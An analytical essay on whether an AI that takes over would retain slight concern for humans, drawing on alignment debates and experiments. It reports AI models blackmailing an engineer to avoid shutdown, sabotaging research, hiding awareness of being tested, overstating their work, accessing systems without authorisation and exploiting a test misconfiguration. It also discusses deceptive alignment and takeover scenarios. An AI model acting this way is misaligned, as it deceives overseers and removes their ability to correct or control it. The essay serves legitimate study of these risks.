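Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a misaligned AI would be like. On one view, its values would be a distorted version of what its developers wanted. For example, if the people rating an AI's answers give high marks to those that look helpful, even when they are wrong, the AI may learn to care more about looking helpful than about helping. What it wants would still involve people and their reactions, and some real concern for them may survive too.

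On the other picture, the AI's aims have nothing to do with what its developers intended. Early in training it picks up some goal more or less by chance, and later it becomes capable enough to understand that its developers will alter it if it misbehaves. It then behaves well to protect its goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Because the good behaviour is only a strategy, rewarding that behaviour doesn't bring the AI's goal any closer to human welfare, and there's no reason to expect the AI to give humans even a trillionth of its concern.

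Several participants in the LessWrong debate thought that Christiano had the first picture in mind and that Soares and Yudkowsky had the second. This explains why the three could agree that alignment might well fail but disagree about what would be left afterwards. A distorted concern could be dreadful, but the AI would still give humans some weight.

Joe Carlsmith reviewed the argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's book shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gives several reasons to lean towards the first picture. Language models begin by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness long before developers start to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. An AI can understand honesty without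 caring about it, but having the concept early makes its motives more likely to form around honesty.

Carlsmith also notes that AIs caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown have mostly done so for reasons that humans can recognise. They were trying to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless in a misguided way, to play a character, or perhaps to survive. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly strange long-term goal. He complains that when AIs face new situations, pessimists count every episode of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that current AIs' motives would look alien if we really understood them.

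However, he mainly hopes that AIs will follow instructions and never attempt a takeover. If an AI has taken over, that is evidence that it doesn't care strongly about people. Suppose that 90% of the AIs developers might build care strongly about people, and that only 1% of these would take over, while half of the remaining 10% would. Then only about 15% of the AIs that took over would care strongly. A takeover is much weaker evidence against slight concern, because an AI that gives humans a billionth of its concern is hardly less likely to seize power than one that gives them none.

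### What current models show

Researchers have begun to test whether values taught to current models in one setting carry over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a known failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it acted unethically, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. They measured the amount of training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

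| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations in the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only has to talk about it, while in the test the AI has to act. Training on this small set of conversations worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct there. Careful reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step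 in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, the rate went back up to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. But that round used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it did not test whether the values would survive rewards that conflicted with them. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

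Other experiments suggest that the effects of such training may not generalize very far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason at length. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

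These findings can all be true, because they concern different models, materials and tests. Together they suggest that developers can sometimes teach a model values that carry over to unfamiliar situations, but can't yet do so reliably. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found one reason. They gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but the models learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. As the argument about proxies would lead us to expect, examples of kind conduct don't determine on their own what a model learns from them. But the experiment also shows that developers have some influence over what it learns, through the documents they train it on first.

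It is also unclear whether tests of Claude measure the model's own values or those of a character it plays. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the misconduct tests. A model may therefore have learned to play a kind character without learning to be guided by kindness when it isn't playing that character.

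Models can also notice that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers had to intervene inside the model to suppress its awareness of being tested before they could interpret the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The audit found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

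Models' behaviour outside tests is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current models pretty well aligned. He said he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, though he thought it would be a close call. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that overstate their achievements and sometimes convince reviewers that unfinished work is done. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed Claude models' unauthorised access to real computer systems on poor security, but also on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

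These experiments don't measure the kind of concern that would matter after a takeover. A model that gave a stranger's welfare a weight of one part in a billion would blackmail him about as often as a model that gave it no weight, because the concern would be too weak to compete with the goal in the scenario. A 22% rate of misconduct therefore doesn't rule out some residual concern, and a 0% rate doesn't show that a model values anyone for their own sake. The experiments do give some indirect support to Christiano's side for models like these, provided that more powerful AIs are still made in roughly the same way. If training often leaves models with recognisable human values, even patchy ones, then failure becomes more likely to produce a distorted version of those values than aims chosen by chance.

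### Would a superintelligence be ruthless by default?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that kindness in language models tells us little about ASI. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic. The AI may imitate humans, or it may have desires about the future and search for whatever actions will fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

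He believes that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not. Consequentialist systems, he argues, instead find every loophole in their objectives. Such an AI with the objective of making a person happy may forcibly drug them, and one taught that lying is bad may learn only that getting caught is bad. As evidence, he cites researchers who built reward-driven systems in the 2010s and found them ruthless unless the programmers worked to prevent it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example from a language model. During a hacking test of OpenAI's o1, the target system failed to start, so the model used a misconfiguration in the testing software to start a new copy of the target that gave it the answer.

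Byrnes argues that imitation must eventually give way to learning from results. He imagines millions of AIs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, mathematics and industry with nobody to teach them. To do the same, the AIs would have to build one new field on top of another without any human input, so solving a famous open problem would not be enough to show they could do it. They would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and he argues that only results could tell them which ideas were good. Over the centuries, he argues, learning from results would dilute whatever kindness they had picked up from human writing.

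Humans are the most natural counterexample, since they pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave humans social instincts through an unusual system of internal rewards that nobody yet knows how to reproduce in an AI. He thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for one himself.

Commenters suggested that developers might not need to copy the human mechanism. One proposed training an AI's character for as long as it keeps learning, so that good values never become a negligible part of what it has learned. He thought this would more likely than not produce nice AIs, though he was less sure about superintelligent ones. Another argued that humans became kind because people are good at spotting false friends, and that AI overseers with access to a model's internal workings could be even better at it. Byrnes answered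 that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what the overseers were looking for, and that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would teach it to hide them. He also argued that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one, so training would at best favour neither and would more probably favour the ruthless agent.

Even in the neutral case, an AI could have Christiano's tiny amount of kindness, because training would not tend to remove it. A ruthless AI can also care whether humans exist. The AI that drugs people to keep them happy needs them alive, even though they would dislike the result. Byrnes's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI would respect what people want than to doubt that its aims would involve people at all.

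The argument also depends on Byrnes's claim that imitation and consequentialism are the only two routes to great ability. His main defense is that he would expect to have heard of a third. One commenter proposed that a model could think at length, write down its best and kindest work, and learn from that. Byrnes expected errors to build up until the model was talking nonsense, but he said people were presumably already trying it and we would find out. Asked what else would count against his view, he said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by rewards alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

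## Would the concern survive the AI's own reflection?

An AI that took over with a slight concern for humans could still lose it later, even if nobody pressured it. It could examine its values and rewrite them, build a successor with different ones, or learn so much that its old values came to mean something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any trace of kindness to disappear at this stage. But the classical argument about how rational agents treat their own goals suggests that even a very weak concern would last.

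### Why an agent would keep a goal it barely has

An agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by its current goals. Imagine an AI that wants paperclips, owns 500 of them and can make 500 more. It could instead rewrite itself to want staples, and to value each staple ten times as much as it now values a paperclip. The rewritten AI would make 500 staples and value them as much as the current AI values 5,000 paperclips. But the current AI makes the decision, and it counts only paperclips. It expects to have 1,000 if it keeps its goal and 500 if it switches to staples, so it keeps its goal.

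The same reasoning covers an AI with a strong goal and a weak one. Let *U*₁ stand for its main aims, *U*₂ for human welfare and *ε* for a very small positive number. The AI maximises

*U* = *U*₁ + *εU*₂

With both terms in place, the AI picks the future that scores highest on *U*. If it deletes *U*₂, it will pick the one that scores highest on *U*₁ alone. But that future was already available before the deletion, and the AI would have picked it if it had scored higher on *U*. So however small *ε* is, deleting *U*₂ can't improve the outcome by the AI's current standard, *U*, and may make it worse, though a smaller *ε* makes the loss smaller.

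However, taking humans into account uses some effort. Let Δ₂ be the human welfare that the extra term secures, Δ₁ what the AI's main aims lose as a result, and *k* the cost of carrying the term at all. The AI has reason to keep the term as long as

*ε*Δ₂ > Δ₁ + *k*

To use the earlier figures, we set the value of everything the AI could do with all its resources to 1, and the difference in value between humans dying and surviving to 1 as well. We set *ε* to one billionth and Δ₁ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, the AI's loss from waiting a month while it builds shelters. The AI then keeps the term unless *k* is more than about 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the value of almost twenty galaxies.

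One participant in the LessWrong debate thought the loss really could be that large, because humans would complicate every plan the AI made. Even working out how much sunlight to leave them, he argued, might not be worth it to the AI. Whether he is right depends on how far the complications spread. If they slowed the AI by 1% for its first ten years, it would end up about five weeks behind and lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could otherwise gain. If they slowed it by 1% everywhere and forever, the loss would be ten million times the weight it puts on humans. The first case seems much closer to the truth, because machines in distant galaxies would have no humans to plan around.

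The argument doesn't show that an AI would keep a concern too weak to affect any decision. Δ₂ is then zero, so the AI saves *k* by deleting the term. Deleting it wouldn't cause any deaths, since the term wasn't keeping anyone alive.

There is also an exception for agents whose goals others can see or guess. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips but still depends on its programmers might consider promising to look after them, then realise that they wouldn't believe it, because its later self would have no reason to keep the promise. It could instead rewrite itself to care about them sincerely, and end up with more paperclips than it would otherwise have had. An AI could equally remove a concern that made it less competitive.

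### Minds without one consistent goal

The argument assumes that the AI has a utility function, meaning one consistent way of scoring every outcome, and that it uses the whole function when it decides how to change itself. A trained neural network may have no such function. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. They write that if an AI's values are like this, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift them.

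Language models give inconsistent answers on matters of judgement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put the same queries to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each without changing any settings. More than half of the queries asking the models to predict the emoji that went with a tweet produced inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent in mathematical reasoning. Predicting an emoji is very different from deciding whether people live, so this is only weak evidence about the values that would matter after a takeover.

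Inconsistent preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose an AI prefers moving people into shelters to scanning them and keeping only the copies, because they would object to the scanning. It prefers scanning them to letting them die, but it also prefers letting them die to sheltering them, because sheltering them would cause delay. Someone could charge this AI a small fee to swap each option for the one it prefers, and after three swaps it would have paid three fees and be back where it started. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it gives a capable agent a reason to make its preferences consistent.

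The AI could become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it reverses the first, people survive only as uploads; if the second, they die; if the third, they live in shelters. The classical argument doesn't determine which to reverse, because the AI has no single *U* by which to compare the results. If the AI tended to resolve such conflicts by giving up whatever it cared about least, it would usually give up a slight concern for humans first.

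### Strong drives and weak ones

Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, treats a trained mind as a collection of "shards", values that training has strengthened in particular kinds of situation. According to an overview of the theory, the shards of a large network may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. A weak concern for humans might keep some influence by negotiating, but stronger drives could also suppress it.

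Turner argued in 2022 that a mind tends to protect its dominant values from drift. Reward strengthens whichever values led to the rewarded action, so a minor value can grow at the expense of the others. An AI that understands this will avoid situations that would strengthen values that compete with the ones it now acts on, much as someone devoted to her children might refuse to try heroin. But by avoiding such situations, the AI could also prevent a slight concern for humans from growing, or cause it to disappear.

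Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, uses the term "alignment stability problem" for the wider question of whether an AI that keeps learning will still have the values its developers gave it after years or centuries. He thinks Turner makes a strong case that a mind's central value would last, but that this doesn't show what would happen to a system that has to balance many goals. Such a system might collapse into a single goal as it reflected and modified itself. Humans don't, but they are less intelligent than such an AI would be, can barely edit their own minds, and don't live long enough for their values to settle completely.

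Whether a small concern for humans would last largely depends on whether an AI's strong drives always override its weak ones or do so only when a lot is at stake. A woman who cares about almost nothing except her career may still step around a snail on her way to work, because doing so doesn't hold her career back. A concern for humans could last in an AI for the same reason. But if the AI followed its strongest drive in every choice that affected that drive even slightly, humans would get nothing, just as they would if its preferences were linear.

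An AI could also leave the concern out of a redesign by mistake. People writing moral philosophy concentrate on what they can justify, so they often leave out fun, even though they value it a great deal in the rest of their lives. Likewise, an AI's concern for humans might be inactive while it designs its successor. If each redesign had a 95% chance of preserving the concern, the concern would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty redesigns and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred. The AI could reduce this risk by first listing all its values, if it could find them all.

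### Disowning the concern

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that reflection would make a very intelligent AI kinder because it would understand what its developers had wanted and correct its own flaws. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI that wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes will see that wanting them leads to more of them, so by its own standards it has nothing to correct. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they also dismiss a plan to trick an AI into thinking it wants a wonderful future so that it will make itself good.

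The cheesecake argument seems to protect a slight concern for humans as well, because an AI that wants people to live will see that this desire helps keep them alive. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect any seeds of kindness to get "ripped out", and they use curiosity to explain why. An AI might start with an impulse to explore, then learn to calculate when new information is worth having. If it didn't value the impulse for its own sake, as humans do, it could discard the impulse and use the calculation.

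The comparison works if the AI's kindness is also a means to something else. An AI that was kind because kindness won approval would have no use for it once approval stopped mattering. But if it wanted people to live for their own sake, calculation couldn't replace the concern, because the concern wouldn't serve any other goal. Whether reflection removes the concern therefore depends partly on whether training produced a terminal value or only a useful habit.

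An AI might also reject its concern because of where it came from. Philosophers have long debated evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that we shouldn't trust our moral beliefs because natural selection shaped them for reproductive success, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these arguments imply that humans should drastically change their values, and that they could lead an AI to drastically change its own. An AI could similarly reason that it cares about people only because human raters happened to reward it for seeming to care.

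However, the AI's main aims would also have come from training, so this reasoning would undermine them just as much. It also works better against beliefs than against wants. A mother who learns that evolution made her love her children need not conclude that the love is a mistake, and she will rarely want to be rid of it. The AI most likely to lose its concern this way would be one that spared humans because it believed morality required it to, since the reasoning could persuade it that it had no good grounds for that belief.

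### When the concept of a human changes

A concern can also fail because the AI changes how it understands the thing it cared about. An agent has to define its goals using concepts that change as it learns. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent's new model of the world contains nothing that clearly corresponds to what its goal referred to.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised this problem in reply to Christiano in 2023. He thought an AI at about the human level might well care about the preferences of beings that currently exist. But he expected "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" all to look like confused ideas to a much more intelligent mind. He imagined someone from a pre-modern society who finds it strange that people in the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those later people do nothing because they no longer think the word "god" refers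 to anything real, not because they have become callous. Habryka suspected that after enough reflection he might give no special weight to beings who already exist.

Christiano replied that this was a prediction about how people would change if they thought for long enough, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing beings. Greenblatt also thought most humans would still choose to keep alive anyone who wanted to live. He added that many agents would probably make commitments before they finished reflecting, so a value that couldn't survive reflection might still influence what happened.

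The comparison with gods also has a weakness. People stopped making sacrifices to gods largely because they decided that there weren't any, but an AI could not discover that humans don't exist. Even if it changed its mind about what humans are, it wouldn't have to stop caring about them, just as people who cared about whales didn't have to stop when biologists decided that whales weren't fish.

A more serious danger is that the AI would keep its concern for humans but change what it counts as human. Someone who loves her country and gained the power to rewrite its culture might preserve everything she loved but change so much else that nobody from the old country would recognise it. An AI could do the same with its idea of a human being. It wouldn't feel that it had stopped caring, so its urge to protect its goals wouldn't alert it to the change.

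*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a dilemma for developers. If they keep adjusting an AI's desires as it learns, the AI may learn to exploit flaws in how they specified what they wanted. If they stop, the AI has to extend its old concepts to new situations by itself. After a takeover, no developer would be making adjustments, so only the second danger would remain.

### Drift that nobody notices

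An AI's values can change without the AI deciding to change them. Herd expects developers to build AIs that keep learning after release, and he thinks an AI's understanding of its own goals is likely to shift as it learns. Turner's guard against drift helps least here, because an AI can avoid a situation that would change its values only if it recognises the threat. An AI that has just taken over would also be in a world unlike any it had trained in, and it would have made much of that world itself.

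If the concern faded slowly, the people alive at the takeover might still be safe. Suppose the weight the AI gave humans fell by 1% a year. After 300 years, the period in Greenblatt's definition of extinction, about 5% would be left. A weight that began at one part in a billion would still be more than twice what the AI loses by delaying its expansion for a month, and the AI would have accepted that delay centuries earlier. But the concern may fade with the AI's experience rather than with calendar time, and an AI that thought and learned a thousand times faster than a person could go through 300 years of experience in less than four months.

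### The successor of a contented AI

An AI with modest wants might have no use for Earth and so leave it alone. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that such modesty wouldn't be reflectively stable. Just as a lazy person might avoid work by creating a tireless servant, an AI that only wants things to go well enough can get that result by building a successor that tries to make them go as well as possible. The successor would then enclose the Sun, even though the original AI's wants never changed.

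*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this to training. Developers could penalise an AI for working harder than a problem required, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce only a superficial patch, which would fail as the AI modified itself and became able to solve problems such as curing cancer. They argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it a little, stopping at the right point, and never building anything that pushes harder.

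This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's being content, but it applies less to an AI that cares about people. A lazy AI wouldn't object to a successor that takes Earth apart, so long as its own needs are met. An AI that wants humans to live would try to pass that concern on, though it might not know how. If AIs find it as hard to align their successors as humans find it to align AIs, a sincere concern could be lost when the first AI hands over power.

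### Could an AI lock its values in?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Hardware errors are the easiest part of the problem. Suppose each stored copy of a bit (a 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If a system keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. Calculations can be protected in the same way if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. The extra work is manageable, because the computing needed for a calculation of *w* steps is roughly proportional to *w* log *w*.

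But error correction only ensures that a computer stores and processes information correctly. An AI whose hardware worked perfectly could still change its values because of something it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, and propose further safeguards for an institution run by AIs. For each important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, tell them the facts in different orders, and have them compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some line of thought kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could forbid it, even if that meant an end to philosophy. The three think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

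These safeguards would help against several of the dangers above. An AI that had redefined "human" would have to justify the new definition to a copy that still used the old one. An exact copy would also preserve a concern too slight for anyone to notice, because copying a network doesn't require understanding it.

However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible. They begin with AIs that share the institution's goals, and leave aside what would happen after a takeover by misaligned ones. An AI that lost its concern for humans might see the loss as moral progress rather than drift, as people now see the change that led their societies to condemn slavery. An AI could also lock in its values after the concern had gone.

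Herd argues that an AI with several open-ended goals has a reason to settle its priorities quickly once it sees that those goals compete for its time and that a later version of itself might abandon some of them. He once hoped this would lock in an early AI's good intentions before it became much more intelligent. He now thinks that is unlikely by default, because the AI would first want to work out which of its goals mattered most, and doing so could change them.

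### Tests on language models

An early experiment in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) measured whether more capable models are more inclined to reconsider what they are doing. The researchers were worried about AIs that behave well only because they have never examined their own aims. A good problem-solver has to notice when a method is failing and return to the purpose behind it. If an AI learned to do this at every level, it would eventually question its highest aims and might abandon any that it didn't endorse on reflection.

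First they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They chose equations meant to make factoring fail. They then cut off each written solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became clearly more likely to say yes shortly before the point where it had switched, which suggests that its switches followed something like a judgement about whether the method was working. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

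A second test used a game with three levers that gave 50, 100 and 150 points on average. None of the four models tested reliably settled on the best lever. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the researchers saw no obvious trend among the more capable models.

The third test was for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers took 50 random sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have. GPT-4 had far fewer circles. When the researchers pointed out a circle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, said yes every time under all six versions of the question.

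Lucassen and colleagues concluded that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them, though they called their results very preliminary. In the first test, different wordings of the question produced quite different answers. The card game is also limited as evidence about terminal values, because a player wants cards in order to win, so removing a circle corrects a mistake about means. A model could make that correction every time and still keep everything it valued for its own sake. Herd looked for more direct evidence in September 2025 and found no experiment on what models conclude when they reason about their own highest goals.

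Later experiments have studied how AI agents' goals change during long tasks. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift further from their goal when they had to adapt over a long period and when they came under adversarial pressure, seemingly in part because they relied more on matching patterns as the record of their work grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that used the same code, also found that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. But these agents got their goals from written instructions. A concern that training had built into the network might last longer in a long task, because reading more text doesn't change the network.

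Self-modification produced more stable results. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and compared the values in the first and last prompts of 54 runs. Some values appeared throughout, whichever model did the rewriting, while others were typical of particular models. Acknowledgement of uncertainty, for instance, was common in the prompts of Claude models and GPT-5.1 but almost absent from those of GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini.

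This stability may partly reflect how little some of the models changed. GPT-4o kept the shared vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of rewriting, but a blind judge couldn't tell its successive changes apart. The paper also warns that stable statements of values don't guarantee stable behaviour. The models edited instructions to themselves, whereas an AI after a takeover could edit its network or build a new one.

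Retraining does alter the network, and it can change values that have little to do with the subject of the training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it had a far larger effect than training on correct advice. Averaging the scores from all the tests would have hidden the change, because it was concentrated in particular areas of behaviour. An AI could lose a slight concern for humans in the same way while its overall character seemed unchanged.

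Researchers can partly limit this damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) left out the training examples that would have changed a model's weights the most. This preserved good behaviour well in Qwen models but only slightly in Llama 3.1, and it took 51% more computation. An AI could use a similar method to protect its own values as it learned, but it would have to consider its concern for humans worth the extra computation, or find a method that needs less.

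## Would competition between AIs wear the concern away?

An AI that cared slightly about humans and never changed its values could still lose all influence over what happened to them if rivals that devoted no resources to humans grew faster. Through selection, AIs that are better at gaining resources, or that developers prefer, become a larger share of all AIs. Selection could therefore eliminate a slight concern for humans even if no single AI changed its values.

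### Why care might not be stable

In a September 2024 LessWrong discussion of whether AIs would be slightly nice, Eli Tyre predicted an explosion in the number of AIs, with a wide range of characters and many of them building further AIs. He expects those that are best at seizing resources, and most inclined to build successors like themselves, to multiply. After many generations, the AIs' collective values would be whichever were fittest in the early days, and those values would shape the universe from then on. Tyre thinks "minute slivers of caring" are especially likely to disappear along the way.

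Competition has in the past produced results that nobody wanted. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

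In game theory, a population of caring AIs is stable only if none of them could gain by ceasing to care. Suppose each AI gives up a fraction *s* of its growth for the sake of humans. An AI that stops grows slightly faster than the rest, so its descendants become a growing share of the population, and nothing in the process brings care back. By this reasoning, universal care is unstable however small *s* is, while universal indifference is stable. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge describes the feared result as a world of identical AIs that maximise only power and reproduction, though he questions whether competition would lead there.

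Punishment could make concern for humans stable. If the caring AIs could reduce an uncaring rival's growth by a fraction *p*, no AI would gain by dropping its concern as long as *p* was larger than *s*, the fraction by which caring reduces an AI's own growth. If caring reduces growth by a billionth, a penalty of two billionths is enough. But punishing also uses resources, so a caring AI that left the punishing to others would outgrow the ones that did it. The caring AIs would need some way to share that work.

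Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough to stop selection, since letting it continue would waste resources they all want. But a tiny concern could save humanity only if some of the early AIs had it and the AIs learned to coordinate before selection had acted for many generations.

### Arnold's gentle transition

In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued that even a gradual and fairly friendly transition to superintelligence would probably end badly. In his scenario, superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, experiments on weaker AIs are a reasonable guide to stronger ones, and defensive systems catch any AI that begins to grow out of control. But nobody fully solves alignment, and groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs come to dominate the solar system.

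Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years of this transition. He includes cases where they die out gradually, become uploads without clearly consenting, or have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like. He is moderately confident in this view, and he considers both the starting assumptions and the 80-year figure unrealistically hopeful.

He argues that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that at least one lineage will decide to spread as fast as it can. For a while there is enough unclaimed matter and energy for everyone. If no coalition is in charge when these run out, lineages can grow only at each other's expense. The AIs think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so many generations could evolve if they put off agreeing on safeguards for even a year. Arnold adds that an AI might care about something subtle but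 not mind if its descendants cared less. It would then have no reason to join a coalition to preserve that concern.

Arnold finds a model for this in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which posthuman minds leave Earth alone while they take other planets apart. Later they move Earth's surface elsewhere to use the core, and eventually they consume what remains. He also describes playing Factorio, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried to spare the native creatures, and when the only oil he could find was inside one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another field. Then creatures near one of his iron mines kept attacking him, and he noticed how much easier the game would be without them.

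The game is a better guide to the early years after a takeover than to later ones. A player with one factory gives up a lot by leaving an oil field alone, but an AI with a thousand stars gives up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Arnold's argument works only if competition is so fierce that even an AI with a thousand stars can't leave Earth alone.

### Hanson's argument

Arnold takes much of this reasoning from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argued that people can hold impractical values today only because they are unusually rich. Wealth per person has risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but this can't continue forever. Even an economy that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

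Populations can keep growing until they use up the surplus. Hanson pointed to groups such as the Hutterites, who have large families and grow much faster than their neighbours. He thought such groups would eventually bring average income down to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevented it. People who can barely support themselves have little to spend on values that don't help them survive. One reader objected that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction where it causes problems. Hanson is less gloomy than Arnold, because he expects our distant descendants to be basically happy, but that wouldn't help humans who had died out.

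In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would shape the colonists at the edge of a civilisation spreading through space. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, and that the process has lasted long enough for selection to take effect. The colonists at the front must then be moving as fast as they can sustain, because slower ones have fallen behind. They spend their resources on launching "seeds" towards new stars, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to found a new colony.

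Hanson doesn't present this as certain. In a later version of the argument, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies similar reasoning within a single civilisation, but makes an exception for a civilisation that locks in its values early.

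Earth might not be safe even far behind the colonization front. In Hanson's model, colonists develop each star system as fast as possible and ignore what happens to it after their seeds have left. He also found that colonists with these values would not leave the solar system until economic growth here had begun to slow, so their fastest growth would happen where humans live.

### Training, markets and the capture of resources

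Before a takeover, people do most of the selecting. Developers decide what behaviour to reward in training, and customers decide which models to pay for. Afterwards, selection depends mainly on resources, because AIs that gather more energy and matter come to run more of the world.

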